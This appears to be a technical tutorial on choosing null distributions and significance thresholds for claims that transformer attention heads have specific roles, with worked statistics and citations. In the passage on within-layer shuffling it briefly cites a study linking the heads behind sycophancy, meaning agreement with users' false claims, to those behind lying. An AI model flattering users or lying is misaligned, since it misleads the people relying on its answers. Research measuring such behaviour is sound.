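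### Treating every set of weights as equally likely

A different null hypothesis ignores logits altogether. It treats every possible row, meaning every set of n non-negative weights that sum to 1, as equally likely. We can picture this "flat null" as a stick of length 1 broken at n − 1 random points, with each piece as one weight. The first piece is longer than x only if all n − 1 breaks fall beyond x, so

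P(weight > x) = (1 − x)^(n−1)

For long rows, the chance that the lift exceeds c is close to exp(−c), so the 95th percentile of lift is about 3.0 and the 99th is about 4.6.

Network scientists call this calculation the "disparity filter" and use it to decide which links in a weighted network to keep. For a node with n links, they divide each link's weight by the total weight of the node's links, which gives a row of values x that sums to 1. They keep the links for which (1 − x)^(n−1) is below a chosen level.

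The flat null is convenient because it needs only n. The price is that it gives every head the same amount of noise. A row drawn from it has a logit spread of about 1.28, whatever head it is supposed to represent, and its logits have a longer tail below the mean than above it. If the head's logits are really Gaussian with some other spread, the flat thresholds have these false-positive rates:

| σ of the head | Flat 5% threshold (lift of 3.0) | Flat 1% threshold (lift of 4.6) |
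|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 3.9% |

At the 5% level, the flat null happens to be nearly right for σ = 1 and σ = 2, but at the 1% level it gives two to four times as many false positives as it should. The disagreement is even larger for maxima. Under the flat null, the largest lift among 1,000 tokens is about 7, compared with about 80 for Gaussian logits with σ = 2. The disparity filter suits networks where nothing is known about how the weights arise, but attention weights come from a softmax, so their spread can be estimated from the row itself.

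### Estimating σ and testing on log weights

The logarithm of an attention weight is the token's logit minus a constant shared by the whole row. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, points out that subtracting the row's mean cancels this constant, so centred log weights are identical to centred logits. The standard deviation of the logits in a row is therefore exactly that of the log weights, and we can compute it without access to the model's queries and keys.

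In the "down" row, the weights 0.579, 0.078, 0.213 and 0.129 have logarithms of about −0.55, −2.55, −1.55 and −2.05. These are the logits 2, 0, 1 and 0.5 shifted down by 2.55, so both sets have the same standard deviation, 0.85. If the logits are Gaussian, this estimate of σ has a standard error of about σ/√(2n), which is 2% of σ for 1,000 tokens and 7% for 100.

The safest estimate of σ comes from rows of the length under test. Yang and Li fitted the profile of ranked logits at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict how many tokens would hold a given share of the weight at 128,000. The prediction was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5.

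Once we have the log weights, we can test them directly and skip the conversion to lift:

t = (target's log weight − mean of the others) / (s × √(1 + 1/(n − 1)))

Here s is the standard deviation of the other n − 1 log weights. For independent Gaussian logits, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which is nearly standard normal in rows of 100 tokens or more. Because the softmax denominator cancels, this test is exact even in short rows and at large σ, where the log-normal formula fails.

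For "The" in the "down" row, t is 2.6 and the p-value is 0.06. The flat null gives a p-value of 0.07, and shuffling the four logits gives 0.25. All three use the same data, so the lower p-values come entirely from assumptions about the distribution's shape, and four tokens are far too few to check those assumptions.

A test on log weights can also detect a consistent preference that a test on mean lift misses. Suppose a head has σ = 2 and gives the target exactly 1/n in every row. The target's lift is always 1, so a test of whether the mean lift exceeds 1 would never detect a preference. But the median lift at σ = 2 is only 0.14, so the target's logit is one standard deviation above the row's mean every time, which a test on log weights would detect after a few prompts.

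A rare large weight can also raise the mean lift while barely changing the mean log weight. If 49 of 50 weights are at 1/n and one is 51 times as large, the mean lift doubles but the mean log weight rises by only 0.08. Lift is the better statistic for a head that only occasionally attends strongly to its target, because lift measures the share of attention the target receives. The mean log weight measures how far the target's logit typically exceeds the others.

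Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *RCSTAT*, argue for analysing logits more generally, because they think softmax exaggerates a few dominant tokens and flattens meaningful differences among the rest. They compared the distributions of raw logits for different parts of a text to decide which stored keys to discard and to identify which parts of a prompt a generated sentence depends on. Within one row, the logarithms of the weights recover everything they want from the logits. Comparing levels between rows requires the raw logits, because softmax removes any constant added to a whole row.

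When σ is large, the smallest weights may be rounded to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In 16-bit floating point (float16), this happens to anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Dropping those tokens would make σ look smaller than it is, so it is better to save the logits or compute the softmax at higher precision. Masked tokens also have weights of zero, but they do have to be left out.

### Where the Gaussian model misleads

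The rows of a head's logit matrix are related. If keys have d components, the matrix of row-centred logits has a rank of at most d + 1, however long the text is, so every row is a combination of at most d + 1 patterns. In practice the number is smaller. In Lee's study of 16 language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, 20 patterns accounted for 98% of the variance on 256-token texts. Some keys score high for nearly every query, which shows up as vertical stripes in a plot of the logits.

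This still allows the logits within a single row to be independent, which is all the quantile table needs, but it means that a token with a large accidental weight in one row will often have one in the next. So 50 rows from one text can contain much less independent information than one row from each of 50 texts. Repeated words also create dependence within a row. Their keys are similar, so their logits rise and fall together, and the row behaves as if it had fewer than n independent tokens.

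Differences in key length are only a minor problem for describing a row with a single σ. If a few keys were much longer than the others, their logits would have a wider spread, but across 5,888 heads, Lee found that the largest squared key length in a text was on average only about 1.5 times the mean.

Position shifts the logits. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, Lee found that the first token's logit was on average 6.1 above the row's mean, and that a token's logit for itself was 1.5 above it. Mahapatra and colleagues note that generated tokens tend to have higher logits for one another than for the prompt, partly because of how models encode position.

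A sink distorts the thresholds more than it does σ. Suppose a row has 256 tokens, the first is 6.1 above the mean, and the others have a spread of 1. Including the first token raises the estimate of σ by only about 7%. But that token takes about half of the attention, so the quantile table would set the threshold for the others at more than twice the correct value. Excluding the sink first, as the sink-adjusted baseline does, fixes both problems. A preference for nearby tokens is harder to handle because it is spread over several tokens.

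**The tails may not be Gaussian.** Thresholds at the 99th percentile and beyond depend on the largest logits, and the evidence on whether those follow a Gaussian is mixed. Tzachristas and colleagues report heavier tails than the Gaussian model predicts in experiments on BERT's attention maps and synthetic logits. If the tails are heavy, noise exceeds the thresholds in the table more often than intended, so too many heads pass.

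Alemanno found the reverse in one of two image collections. On handwritten digits, the logits within a class were close to Gaussian and the weights condensed almost as predicted. On pictures of clothing, the upper tail was too short, with only 0.6% of logits more than two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3% for a Gaussian. At σ = 4.4, about 28 of 256 images still shared the weight, where the model predicts fewer than four. Alemanno attributes this to clusters among the clothing images, which give a query many nearly equal best matches, so the softmax doesn't concentrate the weight on one. Related passages in a text could plausibly have the same effect, which would make the Gaussian thresholds too strict.

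You can check this on any head by standardising the log weights in each row and counting how many are above 2 and above 3. Gaussian logits would give 2.3% and 0.13%. A row of 1,000 tokens should have only one or two above 3, so checking the 99.9th percentile requires counts from many rows.

A head's real preferences inflate the estimate of σ, especially in short rows. If the logits otherwise have a standard deviation of 1 and a preference raises one target's logit by 5, the estimate rises by about 1% in a row of 1,000 tokens and by nearly 50% in a row of 20. In the shorter row, the target then appears to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 5. The t-test therefore computes s from the other tokens only.

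Leaving out one target doesn't remove the head's other preferences. A head that favours nouns, recent tokens and tokens on the same topic will have a large σ even if none of the variation in its scores is accidental. When we test it for attention to the previous verb, all of those preferences count as softmax noise because they are unrelated to that role. But they are systematic, so they don't behave like fresh Gaussian draws on each prompt. If the previous verb is usually recent, a head that only favours recent tokens will repeatedly give it extra weight, and no value of σ in the formula accounts for that.

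## How can the null distribution be measured on a real model?

The Gaussian-logit model can't distinguish attention to the previous verb from attention to anything recent. Researchers can instead keep as much of the real model and text as possible, break only the link under test, and recompute the score many times. This gives a null distribution without assuming its shape. Researchers have broken the link by changing one of five things: the order of the weights in a row, the target's position, the input text, the model's parameters, or the choice of head. These nulls test different hypotheses, so a head can pass with one and fail with another.

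### Shuffling the weights within a row

The cheapest method needs only the attention row itself. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used it to test whether a token at the end of a prompt attends strongly to a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. For one head and one prompt, the test has five steps:

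1. Take the row of attention weights for the query token, at position t.
2. Set aside the weight on the first token, which is usually an attention sink, and the query's weight on itself. The tokens from position 2 to t − 1 are eligible.
3. Add up the weights on the eligible tokens that belong to the prefix.
4. Shuffle the eligible weights among the eligible positions and add up the weights that now fall on the prefix. Do this 500 times.
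5. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose sum is at least as large as the real one. The significance level is 0.01 per head.

The paper's formula takes the real sum over the whole row, which would always give 1, so step 3 assumes it should cover the same tokens as the shuffled sums.

Shuffling keeps every value in the row, so it doesn't require estimating σ or assuming Gaussian logits. The null hypothesis is that the eligible tokens are exchangeable, and if that is true, the test is valid even in short rows.

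The exclusions in step 2 can greatly change the p-value. Suppose the prefix covers 20 of 200 tokens and the sink takes 0.8 of the attention. If the shuffle included the sink's weight, that weight would land on the prefix one time in ten. Even a head that gave the prefix all of the remaining 0.2 would then have a p-value of about 0.1.

Sharp heads have the same problem. If a head puts nearly all its eligible weight on one word of the prefix, one shuffle in ten puts that weight back on the prefix, so the p-value is again about 0.1. Davarmanesh and colleagues test each prompt separately, so this head would almost never pass, even if it did the same thing in every prompt. Averaging the sums over prompts before comparing them with shuffled averages would detect it with only a few prompts. With three prompts, only one shuffle in 1,000 would put all three large weights on the prefix.

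Free shuffling also treats neighbouring tokens as unrelated. In real text, the words of a phrase tend to have related keys, so large weights can come in runs. A contiguous prefix either includes a run or misses it, but shuffling scatters the run across the row, so most shuffled sums are close to the average and the null distribution is too narrow. Suppose adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional token between them. The sum over a 20-token prefix then has a standard deviation about 1.7 times as large as free shuffling suggests. If the sums are roughly normal, a test at the 1% level has a false-positive rate of about 8%.

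A circular shift keeps the runs together by sliding the whole sequence of eligible weights along by a random number of places. Weights that fall off one end re-enter at the other. A row with 200 eligible tokens has 200 arrangements, including the original, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. With 60 eligible tokens it is 0.017, so no head can pass at the 1% level on one prompt.

A block shuffle cuts the row into pieces of, say, ten tokens and puts them in random order. This allows many more arrangements but breaks any run that crosses a cut, so the pieces should be longer than a typical run.

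None of these rearrangements controls for position. The prefix comes early in the prompt, so a head that favours early tokens will pass the test regardless of the prefix's content.

Choosing the query token by its attention to the prefix can also inflate the false-positive rate. For each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues considered the four tokens that end every prompt and chose the one with the highest total attention to the prefix in any prompt. They then tested whether that token's attention to the prefix was high. In the worst case, where the four candidates have independent scores and the test uses the same score as the choice, a nominal 1% false-positive rate becomes 3.9%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because a single prompt decides the choice and the test covers many. They also used the test to rank layers by how often their heads pass, where inflation matters less than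 it would for assigning a role to a particular head.

One remedy is to choose the token on half of the prompts and test it on the other half. Another is to repeat the choice within every shuffle, by shuffling the rows of all four candidates and keeping the largest sum. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the second remedy for a much longer search. Every trial under its null repeats the whole selection of heads, including a shortlist of 192 and a screening pool of 48.

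### Matched positions in the same text

We can rule out a preference for position by comparing attention to the target with attention to other tokens in the same position relative to the query. *Start Making Sense(s)* did this by subtracting previous-token attention before it tested attention to a disambiguating modifier, such as "marinated" before "lamb". The comparison uses different pairs of neighbouring words from the same sentence, so the distance stays fixed. The null hypothesis is that the head attends no more to the modifier than to previous tokens in general. The study ran a one-tailed paired t-test for every head at every training checkpoint, corrected for the number of tests. In the 410-million-parameter model, 11 of the 384 heads passed.

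Passing this test doesn't prove that a head ignores position. In layer 3 of a smaller, 14-million-parameter model, only one head still passed at the end of training. It gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76. But when the researchers separated the modifier from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. Another head in the same layer kept attending to the modifier across the gap.

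The first of these heads could have passed the subtraction because it matches distance but little else. The average over all previous tokens includes function words and very short rows near the start of the sentence, whereas the modifiers are all content words and come later. A closer control would use adjacent word pairs with the same parts of speech at similar places in the sentence, although such pairs soon become scarce.

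If the target's distance varies between prompts, we can instead shuffle the distances among the prompts. Suppose the previous verb is three tokens back in one prompt, seven in another and four in a third. We leave every attention row as it is, reassign the three distances at random, and measure the weight at the new positions. A head that only favours recent tokens will score about the same with real and shuffled distances, because both sets are equally recent. A head that attends to the previous verb will score lower with the shuffled ones. The shuffle should stay within prompts of similar length. It can't test a previous-token head, because the target is always one token back.

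*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses this kind of restricted shuffle on a different problem, testing whether measurements of a model's hidden states improve a classifier that already uses attention features. The shuffles moved these measurements between prompts, but only within the same layer of the same model, which preserved the differences between layers. The classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true cases above false ones, was 0.916 with the real data. The shuffled versions averaged 0.852, and the best of 1,000 reached 0.893. The relevant baseline was therefore 0.852, far above what a classifier with no information would normally score.

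Matched positions can also show how much of a large score is shared background. Basavaraj and Kumar measured the cosine similarity between a head's output at a token and that token's own value vector. This similarity is related to attention but isn't an attention weight. For their null, they replaced that vector with the value vector of a randomly chosen earlier token in the same text. Across nine models with 5,408 heads, the null accounted for 48% to 63% of the original cosine. In GPT-2 small, the cosine was 0.483 and the null 0.299, so a comparison with zero would have overstated the effect more than twofold.

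The null also depended on text length. In GPT-2, 24% of the cosine was specific to the token's own value in texts of 64 tokens, and 41% in texts of 1,024. A null measured on short prompts therefore can't be reused for long ones.

### Matched inputs without the feature

Another way to break the link is to edit the text. The standard induction test, which repeats 25 random tokens, shows why this can be necessary. The target is always 24 tokens before the query, so a head that attended 24 tokens back regardless of content would get a perfect score. To detect such a head, we can replace the first copy with 25 fresh random tokens and measure the weight on the same position again. This removes the repetition but keeps the second copy, the length of the text and the distance the same. An induction head should lose most of its score, while a fixed-distance head should keep it.

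Under the null hypothesis, the edit makes no difference to the weight on the target position, so we can randomly swap the labels "repeated" and "fresh" within each pair of texts and recompute the mean difference. This test needs several pairs, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.0625 with four pairs (16 ways to assign the labels) and 0.004 with eight (256 ways). *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* shuffles labels within matched pairs in this way and treats a target as untestable unless it has at least eight distinct pairs for selecting heads and eight for evaluating them.

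The choice of control determines which explanations a result can rule out. The heads in *Start Making Sense(s)* attend from "lamb" to "marinated", but they might attend to the modifier of any noun. The paper suggests comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", whose noun isn't ambiguous, but leaves the experiment to future research. This control would remove the ambiguity while keeping the modifier and its distance fixed. A head that attended equally in both phrases would be a modifier head, which is a broader role than disambiguation.

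Edits can have side effects. "Pork" and "lamb" differ in frequency as well as ambiguity, and in some vocabularies a replacement word takes more tokens, which shifts the position of every later token. A replacement can also change the target's weight without changing its logit, because removing a word that attracted a lot of attention raises all the other weights in the row. Comparing the target's log weight with those of unedited tokens cancels this effect. However, from the second layer onward, the vectors of later tokens already contain information about the edited word, so their logits can change too. Using several replacements makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of one word.

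### Random weights

All the nulls so far use the trained model. If a head passes them, its pattern could still come from the architecture or the text rather than from training. To test that, we can randomise the model's parameters and run the same analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control more generally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found active regions. The paper reports a similar case in which the researchers randomised all of BERT's weights and ran 300 film-review sentences through the model. Some of the model's internal measurements still correlated with whether the review was positive. The researchers expected a correction for multiple comparisons to remove those correlations. They consider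 it a harder problem when an effect is too large to dismiss as chance but also occurs in a randomised network.

Elhelo and Geva (2024) had already applied a random control to head labels in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices together and projected the product onto the vocabulary to score how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. They counted a head as implementing a relation, such as country to capital, if the correct answer was among the highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the test pairs.

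One comparison used random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained matrices in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, 250 of 1,200 trained heads were classified as relation heads, as were five of the random matrices. In five other models, no random matrix was classified as a relation head.

This supports their 15% cut-off but doesn't provide a null for attention weights, because the value and output matrices determine what a head writes, not where it attends. The random matrices also differ from trained ones in rank. In GPT-2 XL, a head's combined matrix has a rank of at most 64, because it is the product of two narrow matrices, while a random matrix of the same size has a rank of 1,600. Drawing the two narrow matrices at random and multiplying them would give a closer match.

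For attention weights, the obvious control is an untrained copy of the model, but its logits usually vary too little. We can estimate by how much for GPT-2 small:

1. The initial weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the normalised token vectors have 768 components with a variance of about 1.
2. Each component of a query or key therefore has a variance of 768 × 0.02² = 0.307.
3. The dot product of 64 such components has a variance of 64 × 0.307². Dividing by √64 leaves a logit spread of σ = 0.307.

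This assumes that the vectors of different tokens are independent. If they are similar, σ is even smaller.

With σ = 0.307, the 99th percentile of lift in a long row is only about 1.95. If a trained head has Gaussian logits with σ = 1 and no preference for the target, about 12% of its weights exceed that value, so a threshold meant to give 1% false positives would give about 12%. An untrained model produces nearly uniform attention, so using it as the null has most of the same problems as comparing with 1/n.

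Rescaling the logits in each row of the untrained model to the trained head's σ fixes the difference in spread. The result is close to the Gaussian-logit null, except that repeated words still get related logits, which is an advantage. One can also keep the trained keys and point the query in a random direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations among its proposed nulls, and this is a version of that idea for attention. It preserves the keys' lengths and the similarities between them. But it may also need rescaling, because trained queries may point in directions along which the keys vary unusually widely, and a random direction would then give a smaller spread.

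The same paper suggests re-initialising only one part of the network, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Re-initialising a single head's query and key matrices leaves the earlier layers intact, so the head still receives realistic token vectors. A checkpoint shows whether a preference arose after a given stage of training, but the stage must be chosen carefully because preferences can form early. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, attention to the modifier rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run, and the heads had already acquired much of the preference by step 5,000.

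### Why more prompts don't remove an accident

A head can get a high score by chance in two ways. The sampled prompts may happen to suit it, in which case a different sample would give a lower score. Alternatively, its query and key matrices may happen to favour the target slightly, perhaps as a by-product of some other role. These matrices stay fixed after training, so the second effect recurs in every prompt. Collecting more prompts averages away the first effect and gives a more precise estimate of the second.

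Suppose we test heads by the target's mean log weight relative to the other tokens. Each head has a small accidental preference, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A preference of 0.1 gives the target about 11% more weight than an otherwise equal token. The scores also vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If N is the number of prompts, the z-values of the heads have a standard deviation of

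√(1 + N × 0.1²)

instead of the 1 that an ordinary test assumes. The following values are calculated for 144 heads, none with a meaningful role:

| Prompts | Standard deviation of z-values | Share of heads significant at 5% | Expected number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 9% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 31% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 43% | 63 |

As the number of prompts grows, the share approaches one half, because every head attends to its target either slightly more or slightly less than to the average token. These detections are true in the sense that the differences exist and will replicate on new prompts, but they don't show that the heads have a role.

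Permutation tests that shuffle positions or prompts have the same limitation, since they also measure variation over inputs. Matched inputs expose some accidental preferences. For example, a head that happens to favour all modifiers will favour "marinated" before "pork" as well as before "lamb". But no set of inputs can show whether a slight preference for exactly the feature under test is unusual for a head. Showing that requires a sample of other preferences that heads have acquired.

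One way to sample the null distribution is to score the same head on many invented roles of the same kind. For a head that seems to attend nine tokens back, we could score every distance from 5 to 50 over the same prompts. The scores show how much the head's attention varies between arbitrary distances. If nine stands out no more than 23 and 41 do, the head probably has no role involving the ninth token back. The invented roles have to be comparable to the proposed one, since a head that attends more to recent tokens will score higher at 5 than at 50.

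### The model's other heads

Another option is to score the same role in every head and use the ordinary heads as the null. *Start Making Sense(s)* does this informally when it reports that the best head's weight of 0.76 on the modifier was about 3.7 standard deviations above the average for heads in the 14-million-parameter model. That model has only 24 heads, and an extreme score inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, so no head can score more than 4.7 standard deviations above the mean.

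Efron (2004) developed a method that is less sensitive to extreme scores. It comes from statistics and was intended for studies that run hundreds or thousands of similar tests at once. Applied to attention heads, it works like this:

1. Convert each head's score into a z-value, which should follow a standard normal distribution if the usual null hypothesis is true.
2. Draw a histogram of the z-values and fit a normal curve to its central peak, leaving the tails out of the fit.
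3. Use the mean and standard deviation of that curve, the "empirical null", in place of 0 and 1.

In one of Efron's examples, 444 z-values from a study of drug-related mutations had a central peak with a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 1.20. A z-value of 3 is then (3 + 0.35)/1.20 = 2.8 standard deviations above the centre, and its one-sided p-value roughly doubles, from 0.0013 to 0.0026. The correction can also strengthen the evidence. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) reports an empirical null with a standard deviation of 0.75 for a set of HIV data, so the same z-value would be stronger evidence there than under a standard normal null.

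For attention heads, the width of the central peak includes both variation over prompts and accidental preferences. In the toy model with 1,000 prompts, the fitted standard deviation would be about 3.3, so about 5% of heads, rather than 31%, would pass a 5% test. This changes the hypothesis, because a head now has to favour the target more than ordinary heads do, not just have a preference above zero.

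The method assumes that most cases are null. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes the scores as a mixture of a null group and a non-null group, and the central peak represents the null group only if that group is much larger. That assumption is plausible for a rare role, such as attending to an earlier copy of the current token. It is doubtful for a preference for recent tokens, which many heads may share to some degree. If they do, the central peak would sit above zero, and a head with a moderate preference for recent tokens would look ordinary.

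The number of heads matters too. *Size, power and false discovery rates* recommends at least several hundred cases, and GPT-2 small has only 144 heads. The cases can be dependent, as the heads of one model are. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that a seemingly negligible error in the estimated null can change the results substantially. For example, if the mean is 0 and the fitted standard deviation is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the p-value for a z-value of 4 rises from 0.0004 to 0.001.

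Negative controls are a better source for the null when most heads might have the preference. These are cases that researchers know to be null, such as invented roles scored across all heads. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) compared several ways of estimating the null on one set of protein data, which gave between 102 and 240 detections.

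The paper also describes a way to check the null. P-values between 0.5 and 0.99 come mostly from null cases, so they should be spread evenly if the null is right. Only two methods came close to an even spread, and one of them fitted Efron's empirical null to the negative controls. The same check works for attention heads if the model has enough of them for a readable histogram.

An empirical null can be too lenient if it treats heads in different layers as interchangeable. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) selected four heads of the model Gemma 4 31B by switching heads off and measuring the effect. All four were among the 38 of 192 heads that scored highest for copying text. When the copying scores were shuffled among the 192 heads, the probability of this result was 0.0013. Letting each shuffle use the best of three roles and three cut-offs, to allow for the search over them, raised the probability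 to 0.013. But three of the four heads are in one layer and the fourth is in the layer before it. If copying scores are generally higher in those layers, the overlap is less surprising than either probability suggests.

Shuffling only within layers solves this problem. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) did this when testing whether the heads most important for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claims, are also the most important for lying. In one model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both. The overlap remained significant in all eight models tested, with p below 0.0001. A single head, however, can only be compared with the few others in its layer. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so the best head in a layer can't have a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083.

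Training the same model again from different random starting weights, or seeds, gives new draws of the accidental preferences. Comparing heads by number across seeds would make little sense, because the same role can develop in a different head. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model. The head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others. The comparison therefore has to use a property of the whole model, such as the highest score among its heads.

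All nine seeds developed this attention at about the same stage of training, so the preference is unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights. It could still be a by-product of the training data and architecture, which the seeds share. Other seeds are replications rather than a null distribution, because a role that training reliably produces will appear in all of them. Most large models also exist in only one trained version, so the practical options for a null distribution are other heads and invented roles.

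### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Suitable null | What can still produce a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| The query token favours this passage over the rest of the text | Circular shifts or block shuffles of the row, without the sink and the query itself | A preference for early or late positions |
| The head follows a kind of token, not a distance | Other tokens at the same distance, or distances borrowed from other prompts | Another property that the target tokens share |
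| The head responds to a particular feature of the text | Paired inputs without the feature | Side effects of the edit, or a small accidental preference for the feature |
| Training produced the preference | Untrained or re-initialised query and key matrices, with the logit spread matched | A by-product of another role learned in training |
| The preference is unusually strong for this model | Other heads, compared within layers where possible, or invented roles | Too few heads, or controls that aren't comparable |
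| Training reliably produces a head of this kind | The highest score in each of several seeds, compared with the highest scores for invented roles | A by-product of the shared data or architecture |

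## How is a threshold set for one head and for a whole model?

Which quantile of the null distribution should serve as the threshold depends on how many heads, roles and cut-offs the researcher tried. The procedure therefore has a fixed order:

1. Write down the role, the target token, the heads to test and the statistic, such as the mean lift over 50 prompts.
2. Choose the null that matches the claim.
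3. Simulate the null or shuffle the data, and recompute the statistic each time.
4. Take the quantile, which is the 95th percentile for a 5% test of one head.
5. Correct for the number of heads and roles.
6. Test the heads that pass again, on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

We can now work through these steps for the hypothetical head whose mean weight over 50 prompts was twice the uniform baseline.

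### The standard error of a mean lift

With Gaussian logits and a long row, the lift of a preselected token is exp(σz − σ²/2). The average of its square is exp(σ²) and its own average is 1, so its variance is exp(σ²) − 1. Averaging N independent rows divides the variance by N:

standard error of mean lift = √((exp(σ²) − 1)/N)

For σ = 1 and N = 50 this is 0.185, so the normal approximation puts the 5% threshold for one head at 1 + 1.645 × 0.185, or about 1.30. Lifts are skewed, with a few very large values, and correcting for that raises the threshold to about 1.34.

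If the researcher tests 144 heads, the simplest correction divides 5% by 144, so a head needs a p-value below 0.00035. The normal approximation gives a threshold of 1.63, and a first-order correction for skewness gives 1.91. Both are too low, because a null head usually reaches such a low p-value through one prompt with a lift of 20 to 60. Treating the largest of the 50 lifts separately from the other 49 gives a better estimate of about 2.0 for rows of 1,000 tokens.

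These are approximate values for 50 independent rows of 1,000 tokens:

| σ | Standard error | 5% threshold, one head | 5% threshold, 144 heads | Null heads with a mean lift of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 1.13 | 1.29 | practically none |
| 1 | 0.185 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 2.2 | about 10 | 6% |

A lift of 2 is unremarkable for a single weight. As a mean over 50 prompts at σ = 1, it is strong evidence if the researcher chose the head in advance, but it is right at the threshold if the head was the best of 144. Even a million simulated null heads would hardly settle whether it passes, because about 370 of them, give or take 19, should have a mean lift of at least 2, and the corrected test allows 347. At σ = 2, a mean lift of 2 clearly fails the corrected test, since about nine of 144 null heads would reach it.

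The 50 individual weights are more informative than their mean. At σ = 1, a token with a weight of exactly 1/n is half a standard deviation above the row's mean log weight. If all 50 weights are close to 0.002, the target is 1.19 standard deviations above the mean on every prompt, and the average has a z-value of 8.4. If 49 weights are 0.001 and one is 0.051, the average is 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, with a z-value of 4.1 and a p-value of about 0.00002. Both heads pass the corrected test. Even the second never gives its target less than 1/n, which a null head would do on about 69% of prompts.

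So at σ = 1 the head favours its target under either version, though more strongly under one. But the researcher must choose the log-weight test in step 1, because running both tests and reporting the better one doubles the number of tests.

The log-weight test also needs fewer prompts than the test on mean lift. With 50 prompts, σ = 1 and 144 heads, it has 80% power for a head that raises its target's logit by 0.60, which is an expected lift of 1.8. The test on mean lift needs an expected lift of about 2.3 for the same power. Detecting a lift of 1.2 with log weights would take about 540 prompts.

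σ can also vary between rows of the same head, and the sharpest rows dominate the standard error. If 45 rows have σ = 1 and five have σ = 2, it rises from 0.185 to 0.37. Simulating each row with its own length and σ takes care of this, as well as of skewness. One simulated score needs 50 rows of random logits. We pass each row through softmax, read the lift on one fixed token, and average.

### Fifty rows from five prompts

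The standard error assumes independent rows. One query from each of 50 unrelated prompts comes close to that, but ten queries from each of five prompts do not, because a key that scores high for one query often scores high for the next. Suppose there are m rows from each prompt, and the lifts in two rows from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ. Then

effective N = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For Gaussian logits whose correlation between rows is r, the correlation between lifts is

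ρ = (exp(rσ²) − 1) / (exp(σ²) − 1)

With r = 0.5 and σ = 1, ρ is 0.38, which gives:

| Source of the 50 rows | Effective N | Standard error of mean lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 row from each of 50 prompts | 50 | 0.19 |
| 10 rows from each of 5 prompts | 11 | 0.39 |
| 50 rows from 1 prompt | 2.6 | 0.82 |

With five prompts, the 1.34 threshold would give a false positive rate of roughly 15% instead of 5%. Extra rows from those prompts hardly help, because five prompts give at most about 13 effective rows at this correlation.

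The easiest remedy is to average within each prompt and treat the five averages as the data. With so few values, the normal cut-off of 1.645 is too low; the cut-off from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom is 2.13. Prompts from a single template, such as one sentence with different names filled in, can also be correlated, so 50 of them may provide much less information than 50 unrelated texts.

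A permutation test has to preserve the same dependence. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend that genetics researchers shuffle samples rather than genes where they have the choice, because permutation assumes that the shuffled items are independent, and genes usually aren't. In an attention study, the prompts correspond to samples. If the null calls for moving the target within a prompt, we should move it to the same new position in all of that prompt's rows. Brain-imaging researchers similarly shuffle complete images, which, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, preserves the dependence between different parts of the brain.

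### Correcting for 144 heads

Testing 144 independent null heads at the 5% level produces at least one false detection 99.9% of the time, and about seven on average.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false detection among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by testing each of m hypotheses at α/m. This works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

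m must include every test the researcher ran. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide to pooling brain scans from many sites, makes this point about studies that test several measurements and hypotheses as well as many brain regions. If a researcher screens 144 heads for six roles, m is 864, and the threshold at σ = 1 rises from a mean lift of 2.0 to about 2.4.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni without adding assumptions. We sort the p-values and compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Holm argued that this procedure should replace Bonferroni wherever it is used, because it controls the same error rate and never makes fewer detections. In one of his examples, with four true null hypotheses out of ten, the chance of detecting both of two moderate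 effects rose from 0.439 to 0.565. The gain for attention heads is small if few heads have the role. After 40 detections among 144 heads, the limit would have risen only from 0.00035 to 0.00048.

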